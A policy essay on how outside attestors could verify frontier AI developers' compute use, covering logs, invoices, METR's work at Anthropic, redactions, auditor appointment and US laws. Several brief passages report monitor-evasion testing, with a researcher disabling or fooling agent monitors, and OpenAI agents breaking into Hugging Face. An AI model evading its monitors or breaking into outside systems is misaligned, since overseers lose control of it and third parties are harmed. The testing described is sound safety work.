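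An attestor with the raw scheduler log and the suppliers' invoices can vouch for amounts. It has to receive the whole log or write its own queries. An export prepared by the developer's staff is no more reliable than a summary table, because a filter that dropped one account could remove thousands of jobs without leaving a trace in the remaining rows. The attestor still doesn't know what the jobs did, so the second sentence in the table refers to jobs "labeled" as customer service.

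An attestor can verify some claims from the amount of compute alone. If the 512 serving chips ran at full speed in 8-bit arithmetic for all 90 days, they could perform at most about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An attestor who had read only the invoice could therefore sign that those chips performed no more than 10²⁵ FLOP for any training run in that period. The 4,096 training chips could in principle have performed 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in their 20 days, so the attestor would need to know more about their work. A developer with hundreds of thousands of chips has capacity so far above the limit that an attestor could never verify the claim from invoices alone.

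To attest that 36 percent of the chip-hours actually served customers, the attestor has to examine a sample of the jobs and talk to the people who ran them. A sample is enough for this claim because a few mislabeled jobs would hardly change the share. Attesting to the FLOP limit takes more than a sample, since a single run missing from the log could violate it.

Employee-like access lets the attestor test ways the log could fail. The attestor could start a small program on a server without using the scheduler, or ask an administrator to change an old entry, and then check whether any record shows what happened. A test of a different system suggests that this is useful. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors its AI agents. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled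 or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. Neither finding would have been easy to get from a description of the software.

"Employee-like" is a loose term, however. Most employees of a large company can't read its cloud bills or administer its clusters, and a secret project would be hidden from them too. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, which may or may not include billing and scheduler records. An attestor of compute use would need to see what a senior cluster administrator and someone in finance can see, but it could do most of its work with read-only access.

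All the evidence so far, except the invoices, comes from systems that the developer's administrators control. Instruments that the attestor installs and guards remove much of this dependence. Power meters on each server could probably confirm today that chips reported as idle were idle, but network taps and detectors of hidden training still need testing on production clusters. An attestor therefore could not yet sign the last sentence in the table, which would in any case cover only the facilities in Schedule A.

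### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic is probably the closest a frontier developer has come to such an examination. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR published its findings on November 5.

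*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR had more access than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to try those models itself. It also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. An attestor would need similar dates to check the 14-day wait Anthropic has promised.

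*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR could "confidently" rule out growth in training compute as the reason for the acceleration, based on private training compute data. This is a substantial finding for an outsider to reach about a frontier developer's compute. But it depends on Anthropic's figures being right, and METR is not known to have compared them with scheduler logs or cloud invoices. On the ladder of access, METR had more than summary tables and had some of the interviews from the third step, but it seems to have skipped most of the second.

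METR wanted to know how fast Anthropic's models were improving and why, so that gap doesn't make its work poor. Anthropic's management made no claim about its chip-hours for METR to test against agreed criteria, and METR gave no opinion at a stated level of assurance.

As part of the assessment, METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its compute between capabilities and safety, which would have been closer to a compute attestation. Anthropic dropped the check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. Bot Mutiny gives no reason, and the reason could be innocent, such as a lack of time or of an agreed definition of safety work. Dropping a check would be harder in a formal attestation, because the IAASB's standard forbids an auditor to accept a change in the terms of its work without a reasonable justification, or to disregard evidence it had already gathered.

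METR's staffing gives a rough idea of how much staff time regular attestations would take. Its assessment took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 138 working days. Larsen and Dean's reports would describe about 30 randomly chosen projects every two weeks, or 165 over eleven weeks. If a reviewer needed one day for each project, those descriptions alone would take more time than METR's entire assessment. Interviewing one person about each project would mean 11 times as many interviews as METR held. A team of about ten might still manage the whole job, which is a small expense for a company that spends billions of dollars on compute. The developer's staff would also need time for the interviews.

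### Redaction rights

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment without METR's consent. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. When Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The withheld items included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

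METR could still publish its main conclusions, so a developer can evidently keep its secrets and let an outsider issue a verdict. But METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment more than was ideal. Much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to interpret it. Readers who could see that evidence might well disagree with METR.

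Redactions would weaken an attestation of how much research was capabilities work much more than an attestation that a log agreed with an invoice. Two competent auditors who compared the same log and invoice should reach almost the same answer. Classifying research requires judgments about individual projects, and a reader who can't see the projects has to accept the attestor's judgment on all of them.

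### The four-developer pilot

METR had already tested a different arrangement from February 16 to March 16, 2026, in a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI of the risks from their internal AI agents. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then decided which of its non-public information could appear in the public report. The table compares the pilot with METR's later work at Anthropic.

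| METR's work | What METR received | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Four-developer pilot | The most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning; non-public information on their capabilities, use and monitoring, and on the pace of progress | Withhold or anonymize its non-public information; leave silently before approving any of it for publication; not veto the report |
| Evaluation of Mythos 5.1 | Benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire, one interview and ten business days' use of the model | Review and edit the text |
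| Assessment of AI R&D acceleration | Internal data, a private version of Anthropic's risk report and about 15 interviews | Decline requests; redact non-public information; not control METR's conclusions |

More access to records doesn't always come with more access to models. In the pilot, METR could use the companies' best internal models, but in its longer assessment of Anthropic it used none of the unreleased ones. An attestor of compute use would hardly need to use a model. It would need bills, logs and equipment lists, which developers are less used to showing evaluators.

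The pilot is encouraging because four competitors gave the same outsider sensitive information at about the same time. METR and Redwood Research have also spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system that monitors its agents, according to Bot Mutiny. They found vulnerabilities, and OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems.

Letting developers withdraw silently from a compute attestation would be a serious problem. Those that expected bad results could drop out, and the public would see reports only from those that expected good ones. A fixed schedule would largely solve this, because if a developer had promised a report every two weeks, the public would notice when one didn't appear.

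METR also explicitly noted redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. Both were sensible concessions for persuading four companies to join a first attempt. But a developer that slows down because its rivals have promised to do the same needs to compare their figures with its own, so an attestation would have to use the same definitions and disclosure rules for every developer.

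Anthropic has since offered more access. In October, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team employee-like access, was working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and was in early discussions with several other organizations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic separately plans to have embedded evaluators monitor measurements such as its compute allocation, which could restore the check that it dropped. It has also published an estimate of the safety share for one July week. As a convenient first test, an attestor could ask for that week's log, repeat the classification and report how far its result differed from the estimate.

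### Why a developer might refuse

Anthropic says it can't share compute and training information publicly because it is commercially sensitive. A detailed log would be more sensitive than a total. A few hundred entries that named each job's owner, code and dataset, as Larsen and Dean propose, would show a competitor which ideas a developer thought were worth funding. Anthropic said that its redactions aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable even for someone who cares only about slowing AI down, because an attestation that leaked better training methods to every competitor could speed up the whole industry.

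The attestor's own security matters too. METR (2026) reported two incidents that it considered near-misses. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and spent a substantial amount of credits. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either incident. A collection of logs from several frontier developers would be a more attractive target than any one log, so an attestor should hold as little as possible. METR (2026) sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed, which also limits how much any one employee can leak.

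Customers have their own privacy interests. To check that chips served customers, an attestor needs to know which accounts sent the requests, who paid and roughly how much text the model processed. It doesn't normally need the text itself, except to check whether conversations later became training data. Software could run that check inside the developer's systems and report only the number of matches.

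Compute used under zero-data-retention contracts is harder to classify, because it leaves no transcripts for an attestor to read. Larsen and Dean cover its classification in a separate appendix. If a fifth of the compute serving customers in their slowed-down example were under these contracts, about 10 percent of all compute would have no transcripts.

A developer could hide training data by having a friendly company generate it as a customer, because the developer could then truthfully say that it had deleted its own copy. An attestor could still examine billing records, which the developer needs to charge customers. Among customers whose data the developer says it has deleted, the attestor should find out who owns the largest, check that their money comes from outside the developer's group, and look for payments from the group to them. If it can't identify a customer, it should report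 that customer's chip-hours as unverified rather than count them as customer service.

### Ways to protect confidential records

The simplest protection is a review room. The attestor reads the records on the developer's premises, on a computer with no internet connection, and takes away only notes that the developer has checked for secrets. American courts use similar arrangements in patent disputes, where one company's experts have to read a competitor's source code. A review room would suit the third step of the ladder well, because reading code and settings for 30 projects doesn't require copies.

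A reading room has two weaknesses. First, the developer chooses what to load onto the computer, so the attestor should check each file against a hash it received before choosing the sample. Second, auditors have to keep evidence for their opinions in case someone challenges them later, but the attestor leaves the files behind. The developer could store a sealed copy of everything the attestor read, while the attestor kept the hash. In a dispute, they could open the copy and use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed it.

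Automated queries limit access further, because the attestor never sees individual entries. It might ask for the total chip-hours of all R&D jobs in the first two weeks of September and receive a single number. For the FLOP limit, the software could add up the FLOP used by all jobs that updated the same model and report only whether any model's total exceeded 10²⁵.

Totals can still reveal secrets. An attestor could ask for all R&D chip-hours, then for the same total without mchen, the researcher in Larsen and Dean's sample log. The difference would be mchen's 96,000 chip-hours. The software could refuse to answer questions about small groups of jobs, but an attestor could sometimes get around that limit by combining several permitted answers. The software could also add a random error to each answer. An error of up to 200,000 chip-hours in either direction would largely hide mchen's job.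 For a developer with 500,000 chips, that is only 0.12 percent of the 168 million chip-hours available in two weeks. For the much smaller hypothetical developer, it is 6.5 percent of the 3,072,000 chip-hours used in the whole period, which is too large an error to support the 36 percent claim. The software would also have to limit repeated questions, because averaging many answers would remove the errors.

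Queries work best for the largest developers, which also have the most to hide. But queries can't detect false labels, so someone still has to read a sample of the original entries in the review room.

Zero-knowledge proofs have the same limitation. A developer that had committed to its log could prove that the entries added up to its published percentages without showing any entry, even to the attestor. Adding up a million entries takes very little computation compared with running a large model, so this should be far easier than the proofs about inference and training discussed earlier. The proof would guarantee the arithmetic, but the attestor would still need other evidence that the entries were true.

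Hardware could eventually supply some of that evidence. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, each AI chip shares a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors all data going in and out. These processors combine their records across many chips and certify statements such as "this model used less than 10²⁵ FLOP", without revealing the exact figure. Opening the enclosure erases the key that signs the statements. Petrie and colleagues want anyone to be able to inspect the design, because they doubt that rival states could agree on an inspector they all trusted. They are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security. Even a perfect version would reveal little about a job's purpose.

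A review room combined with queries is the most practical choice for a first attestation. It needs no new hardware, and the developer can watch what the attestor reads. Proofs could later replace some of the queries.

### What the attestor sees and what the public sees

All of these methods protect secrets from the attestor. A developer might give the attestor much more freedom if it knew that little of what the attestor saw would become public. Anthropic's August risk report shows how much it can matter that someone reads both the public and private versions. Brinsa recounts that the public version described AI as speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version's central estimate was just below two, and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the indicators implied an acceleration by a factor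 of 1.97.

The public sentence was defensible, but it implied less acceleration than the private evidence did. Chan and Huamani report METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could warn readers without publishing the private report. An attestor could do the same if a developer reported "under 20 percent" for capabilities R&D when its best estimate was 19.7 percent and its staff thought 21 percent quite possible.

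METR has not always had, or used, the opportunity to judge what a developer left out. When it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk, it received both the redacted and unredacted drafts and commented on the redactions. When it reviewed the automated R&D section of the February 2026 risk report, it relied partly on non-public evidence but did not consider whether Anthropic was right to exclude that evidence. The 2025 practice is better. An attestor should always read the unredacted version and say whether the missing parts would change a reasonable reader's view.

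Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that even this isn't enough, and that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that readers can form their own views. Cotra, who works at METR, accepts that outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but doesn't want them to have to trust evaluators' judgment on hard questions. Publication would also let competitors copy good safety practices, bring in scientists who don't profit from faster AI, and show which evaluators were competent.

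Cotra's argument is about the risk of losing control of AI, and only part of it applies to compute use. Learning how a developer monitors its agents may make competitors safer, but learning which experiments it runs may help them develop AI faster. Cotra also complains that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify, whereas a developer can make quite precise claims about chip-hours. Her point about judging the evaluators does apply fully, because readers who learn only that an attestor was satisfied can't tell whether it read three scripts or 300.

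The public should therefore see how the attestor worked, even where it can't see the records themselves:

| Subject | What the attestor must see | What the public must see |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities | Addresses, equipment lists, leases and suppliers' bills | Number of facilities and total capacity, perhaps rounded |
| Use of the chips | The whole log | Totals by category, unexplained chip-hours and the definitions used |
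| Sampled projects | Code, settings, outputs and interviews | How the attestor chose them, how many it read, what errors it found and a short description of each |
| Customers | Accounts, payments and amounts of text | Share of compute, and how much of it the attestor couldn't verify |
| Access | Every request and the developer's answer | The highest step of access reached, and the subject of each refusal or important redaction |

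Total capacity will probably cause the most argument. Rounding it to the nearest 100,000 H100-equivalents would hide much of the detail from competitors but still let readers notice if capacity doubled in a year.

The list of refusals should be the only part the developer has no right to redact. A developer with four cloud suppliers might decline to show the bills from one and still obtain a carefully worded opinion on the other three. The attestor should state in the opinion that it saw bills from only three of the four suppliers, but it wouldn't have to name the fourth or explain the developer's reasons.

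## Who pays, appoints and believes the attestor

An attestor that has read every log and invoice can still sign a misleading opinion if an honest one would mean losing next year's contract. Its independence depends on who selects it, pays it, and can dismiss or overrule it. A developer can overrule an attestor without changing its conclusion, by narrowing the scope of the work beforehand or redacting the report afterwards.

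### Four ways to appoint an attestor

| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who can dismiss | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor hired by the developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, often just by not renewing the contract | The developer, through scope and redactions |
| Auditor appointed by government | A public agency | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | The agency | The agency, if it controls publication |
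| Auditor chosen jointly with competitors | The developer and its competitors | A shared fund | All of them acting together | An arbitrator they agreed on in advance |
| Panel with a foreign rival's nominees | Both governments, with a neutral chair | Both governments, in fixed shares | Each government, but only its own nominees | Nobody; members publish their disagreements |

In financial audits, the company being audited pays the auditor, and this arrangement is the quickest to set up. But there are very few frontier developers, so an attestor that specializes in compute would depend heavily on each one. If it had six clients paying equal fees, one unwelcome opinion could cost it a sixth of its income. A large accounting firm could easily absorb that loss, but it might also sell the developer other services and want to protect that business. American rules for listed companies reduce these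 pressures by having independent directors, rather than executives, hire and fire the auditor. They also require the partner in charge to be replaced after five years. A developer could adopt both rules for a compute attestation without waiting for a law.

A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues, provides good evidence that the method of appointment matters. Normally each factory chose and paid its own pollution auditor, and auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant, and the factories cut their pollution. The effect on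 compute attestations would probably be smaller, because a well-known attestor has more reputation to protect than the Gujarat auditors did, but a central pool and repeat checks would be easy to copy.

If a government appoints the attestor, the developer does not choose it, but the government has its own interests. It may want its country's developers to stay ahead of foreign rivals, and it may be a large customer of one of those developers.

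Competing developers could choose an attestor the way the two sides in an arbitration often choose an arbitrator, by striking names from a list until one remains. None of them could then easily dismiss the attestor as biased. But if they all wanted to look restrained, they could agree on a narrow definition of capabilities R&D, and the attestor would apply it faithfully. Outsiders should therefore help write the definitions.

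An attestor can also lose its independence gradually, through daily contact with the people it checks. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in September that evaluators work inside frontier developers to confirm that a slowdown is real. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that embedded auditors befriend staff and then find it hard to criticize them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo also thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents. As a compromise, an on-site team could collect the evidence, and colleagues who never work there could sign the opinion.

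Free services can also make an attestor dependent on the developer. Stan reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) that METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. The model METR used came from the same family as the attacking agents. An attestor that used AI reviewers to read every project would face the same problem, so it should buy its own credits and use a different developer's model for at least some of the work.

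### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed an accord with the White House on the safety of advanced AI. The accord has no legal force, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of it as "nonbinding". The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that President Trump's administration treats it as "morally binding" and that federal legislation could follow.

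The accord originally had no dates. On December 3 the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to the dates Stan lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). By December 31, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The companies set no date by which the auditors must finish any work.

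None of these commitments mentions compute use. The auditors are to assess whether safety controls work, so they would have no reason to check scheduler logs unless a developer made a compute limit one of its controls. But OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers that have announced slowdowns, both signed them. Each should have an outside auditor under contract by January, and could add a statement about chip-hours to the contract if the auditor had the skills to check it.

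### Criticism of company-chosen auditors

Avani Desai (2026), the chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, argues in *Schellman CEO* that the accord has a large gap because it doesn't define who is qualified to do the audits, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both keep the promise while commissioning audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls, or agree on a scope that left out the main risks, and customers could mistake the favorable report for a broader endorsement.

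Desai has a commercial interest in this argument, as the article discloses. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so requiring minimum qualifications and accreditation would probably bring it business. But the criticism deserves to be taken seriously because the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association for likely buyers of audits, raised a similar objection to California's rules. It complained that an organization could win state approval without a minimum level of experience, a record of comparable work or independent validation of its methods.

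Neither the White House nor the six companies appear to have answered Desai publicly. The administration's general position may be the closest to a reply. At the accord's launch, the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A voluntary accord could also be easier to tighten once auditors know what works, but vague promises are hard to check. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, 2025) examined an earlier set of pledges and made recommendations about underspecified commitments and public transparency.

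### California's rules for verifiers

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors on September 9, 2026. One of them, SB 813, creates a system for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to publish the criteria and application rules. The agency doesn't have to approve any organization by then, so the first designation could come later.

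A verifier may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but can't let the fee depend on the result. The agency must also consider whether the verifier is free from the company's control. No company has to hire a verifier, but the Business Software Alliance fears that audits will become compulsory in practice, because a court hearing a claim of harm from AI may treat an audit that followed an identified standard as relevant evidence. OpenAI, which the alliance lists as a member, supported both laws, Xinhua reports in *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

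The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors and allows only registered auditors to conduct covered audits from January 1, 2029. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors can't negotiate for a job with a client during an audit. The legislature dropped a provision that would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, so they can start negotiating as soon as the audit ends.

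SB 813 doesn't mention compute use. Both laws define a covered audit as one that assesses controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. No California law requires a developer to limit or divide its compute in a particular way, so a voluntary compute attestation probably wouldn't qualify, though it might if the developer wrote a compute limit into the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to publish and follow.

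SB 813 could still help indirectly. The agency has to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These groups would be a convenient place to draft criteria for a compute claim.

### The Illinois audit duty

Of these schemes, only Illinois's legally requires an audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party to conduct one every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The duty applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue.

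The developer selects and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, though the developer may require the auditor to read them in a review room and may restrict note-taking. The lead auditor signs the report, and the developer has 30 days to publish it with redactions. The audit rules don't prevent the developer from choosing a more agreeable firm the following year.

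The audit covers compliance with the developer's safety framework and related duties. Compute appears only in the definitions, where the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. An auditor might have to check a model's total FLOP to decide whether the rules apply to it. That would be a small step towards compute attestation, but it wouldn't show how the rest of the developer's chips are used.

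A developer could voluntarily widen the audit. The law requires it to comply with its own framework, so if it promised there to keep capabilities R&D below 20 percent of compute, the auditor would have to check whether it had. This resembles Larsen and Dean's plan to start with SB 53 frameworks, except that in Illinois an independent auditor would have to check the promise.

| | White House accord | SB 813 | Illinois law |
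|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to hire an auditor | Voluntary promise, by December 31, 2026 | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Who selects and pays | The developer | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer |
| Subject of the work | Safety controls | AI risks | Compliance with the safety framework and related duties |
| Does it reach compute use? | No, unless a control limits compute | No, unless state law comes to require it | Only through the 10²⁶ threshold, or a promise in the framework |

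### The price of a false statement

The Illinois law prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their safety frameworks, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can bring a case. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

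These penalties are small compared with the cost of compute. If a developer with 500,000 H100s secretly moved 1 percent of its compute to capabilities R&D for a year, the work would use 43.8 million chip-hours, worth about $175 million at $4 each. If it published 26 false reports that year and an Illinois court counted each as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $1 million + 25 × $3 million = $76 million. A developer that thought it had a one in five chance of being caught would expect to pay about $15 million, and would probably worry more about the scandal.

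A false statement can cost a company far more under securities law. Investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a materially false statement in a registration document such as an S-1, without proving that the company lied on purpose. An auditor named as having certified part of the document can be liable for that part. If investors had paid $20 billion and the falsehood accounted for a 2 percent fall in the shares' value, they could claim up to $400 million. An executive who willfully and knowingly makes a false statement of material fact in a required filing can face up to 20 years in prison.

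Securities laws protect investors, to whom an extra 1 percent of compute for research might not be material. Shareholders might be pleased to learn that the company was further ahead than it had admitted. The share price then wouldn't fall, and they would have no loss to recover. A securities filing therefore works best for statements that also matter to a company's profits, such as its total compute or the share that serves paying customers.

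A law on compute reports could base the penalty on the amount misreported. The US False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government, makes offenders pay three times the loss. Three times the value of the hidden chip time in the example is about $526 million. A compute law should also punish lying to the attestor, as US rules already punish officers of listed companies who mislead their financial auditors. No such compute law exists. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June 2026, has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblowers.

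### Whistleblowers

Penalties deter violations only if someone finds out about them, and employees may know about a hidden project that no sample would reach. If 40 people know about it and each independently has a 2 percent chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or 55 percent. If only five people know, the chance is about 10 percent. Hidden research may need fewer people as AI agents take over the work, so whistleblowing will probably become less likely to expose it as the research becomes more worrying.

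Illinois gives special protection to employees who report violations of its law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A cluster administrator who noticed 8,000 missing chips, or an accountant who noticed the rent for them, might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. A false compute figure might not count as a violation or as such a danger unless it was part of the safety framework.

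The attestor's employees need protection too, since they may see a manager soften a finding to please a client. AB 1405 bars registered auditors from retaliating against whistleblowers on their staff, and it lets members of the public report misconduct to the state. The state can then investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

Paying whistleblowers could also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. This is another reason to put some compute figures in a securities filing, since an employee who exposed a lie there might receive enough to make up for a lost career.

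### Convincing a domestic competitor

A domestic competitor has several ways to check an attestation. It may rent chips from the same cloud companies as the developer, and it hires the developer's former engineers. It can also complain to the same regulators, although the Illinois law gives it no right to sue.

The competitor should ask the attestor to name it in the opinion. American courts are generally more willing to let a reader sue a careless auditor if the auditor knew the reader would rely on the report, though the rules vary by state. Schedule C of the earlier sample opinion listed such readers. A competitor on that list could sue the attestor over a negligent opinion, while one that found the report online might have no claim.

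With these protections, a competitor might reasonably accept an auditor the developer hired, at least for claims based on invoices and logs. Estimating the share of compute used for capabilities R&D requires judgment, so for that claim the competitor would have good reason to demand that it and the developer choose the auditor together.

### Convincing a foreign government

Courts and regulators reassure a competitor because they are independent of the developer, but a foreign government may suspect that they aren't, or that the state would order them to ignore violations. The White House task force that agreed on the auditor deadlines would do little to ease this suspicion, because the director of national intelligence chairs it. A government that wanted a secret project to continue could classify the work, which would make it a crime for employees to tell a foreign power about it.

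An example with invented numbers shows how much this suspicion matters. Suppose that the competitor and the foreign government both start out seeing a 50 percent chance that the developer is hiding a large training run, and that an honest developer gets a clean opinion 95 percent of the time. The competitor thinks a cheating developer would get one 10 percent of the time. The foreign government thinks the state would help a cheating developer in four cases out of five and ensure a clean opinion, which raises the figure to 82 percent.

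| Reader and attestor | Chance that a cheat gets a clean opinion | Belief in cheating after a clean opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic competitor, domestic attestor | 10% | 10% |
| Foreign government, domestic attestor | 82% | 46% |
| Foreign government, panel with its own nominees | 20% | 17% |

The domestic attestor's opinion lowers the foreign government's belief that the developer is cheating only from 50 to 46 percent. More thorough work by the same attestor would barely change this, since the figure would still round to 46 percent even if the attestor caught every developer that cheated without the state's help. The foreign government needs evidence that the developer's state couldn't have arranged.

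Collecting some of this evidence wouldn't require anyone's permission. Harack and colleagues distinguish unilateral verification, such as satellite images and intelligence work, from cooperative verification, in which a state helps its rival check. Unilateral methods can reveal large data centers and power lines, which helps test the developer's list of facilities, but they can't reliably reveal what the chips are computing.

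The easiest cooperative step would be for the developer to send the daily hashes of its records to the foreign government as well as to the attestor. The developer's own state then couldn't help rewrite the records without the foreign government noticing, though the records could still have been false from the start.

Foreign nominees on the panel would address that problem more directly, especially if they could choose the samples and bring their own instruments. They wouldn't need to read the code. The 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles let the United States and the Soviet Union station inspectors outside one of each other's missile factories. The inspectors checked what came out of the gates without having free access to the factory. Foreign nominees could similarly guard power meters and network taps around a cluster while domestic members read the sensitive files.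 Tamper-resistant hardware would help only if the foreign government could examine how it was made.

For checks that involve secret files, Harack and colleagues propose a data center that both sides have verified, where software could test private records and release only the result. They don't think states can verify each other's compliance with rules about computation in data centers today, but expect that they could after five years of serious effort. A foreign government is therefore unlikely in 2027 to accept a broad claim such as "no frontier training", but it might accept a narrower one, such as that a particular building drew almost no power for 90 days.

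The developer's own government may be the main obstacle to inspections. Harack and colleagues describe a tradeoff between transparency and security, because the access that proves compliance can also expose military or intelligence work. Keeping such work in separate buildings would make inspections easier to accept, but the foreign government would then want to know what was happening in those buildings. Reciprocal inspections would give each side a reason to tolerate the intrusion. A domestic attestor could also earn some foreign trust by publishing an adverse opinion about a developer that the attestor's government supports.
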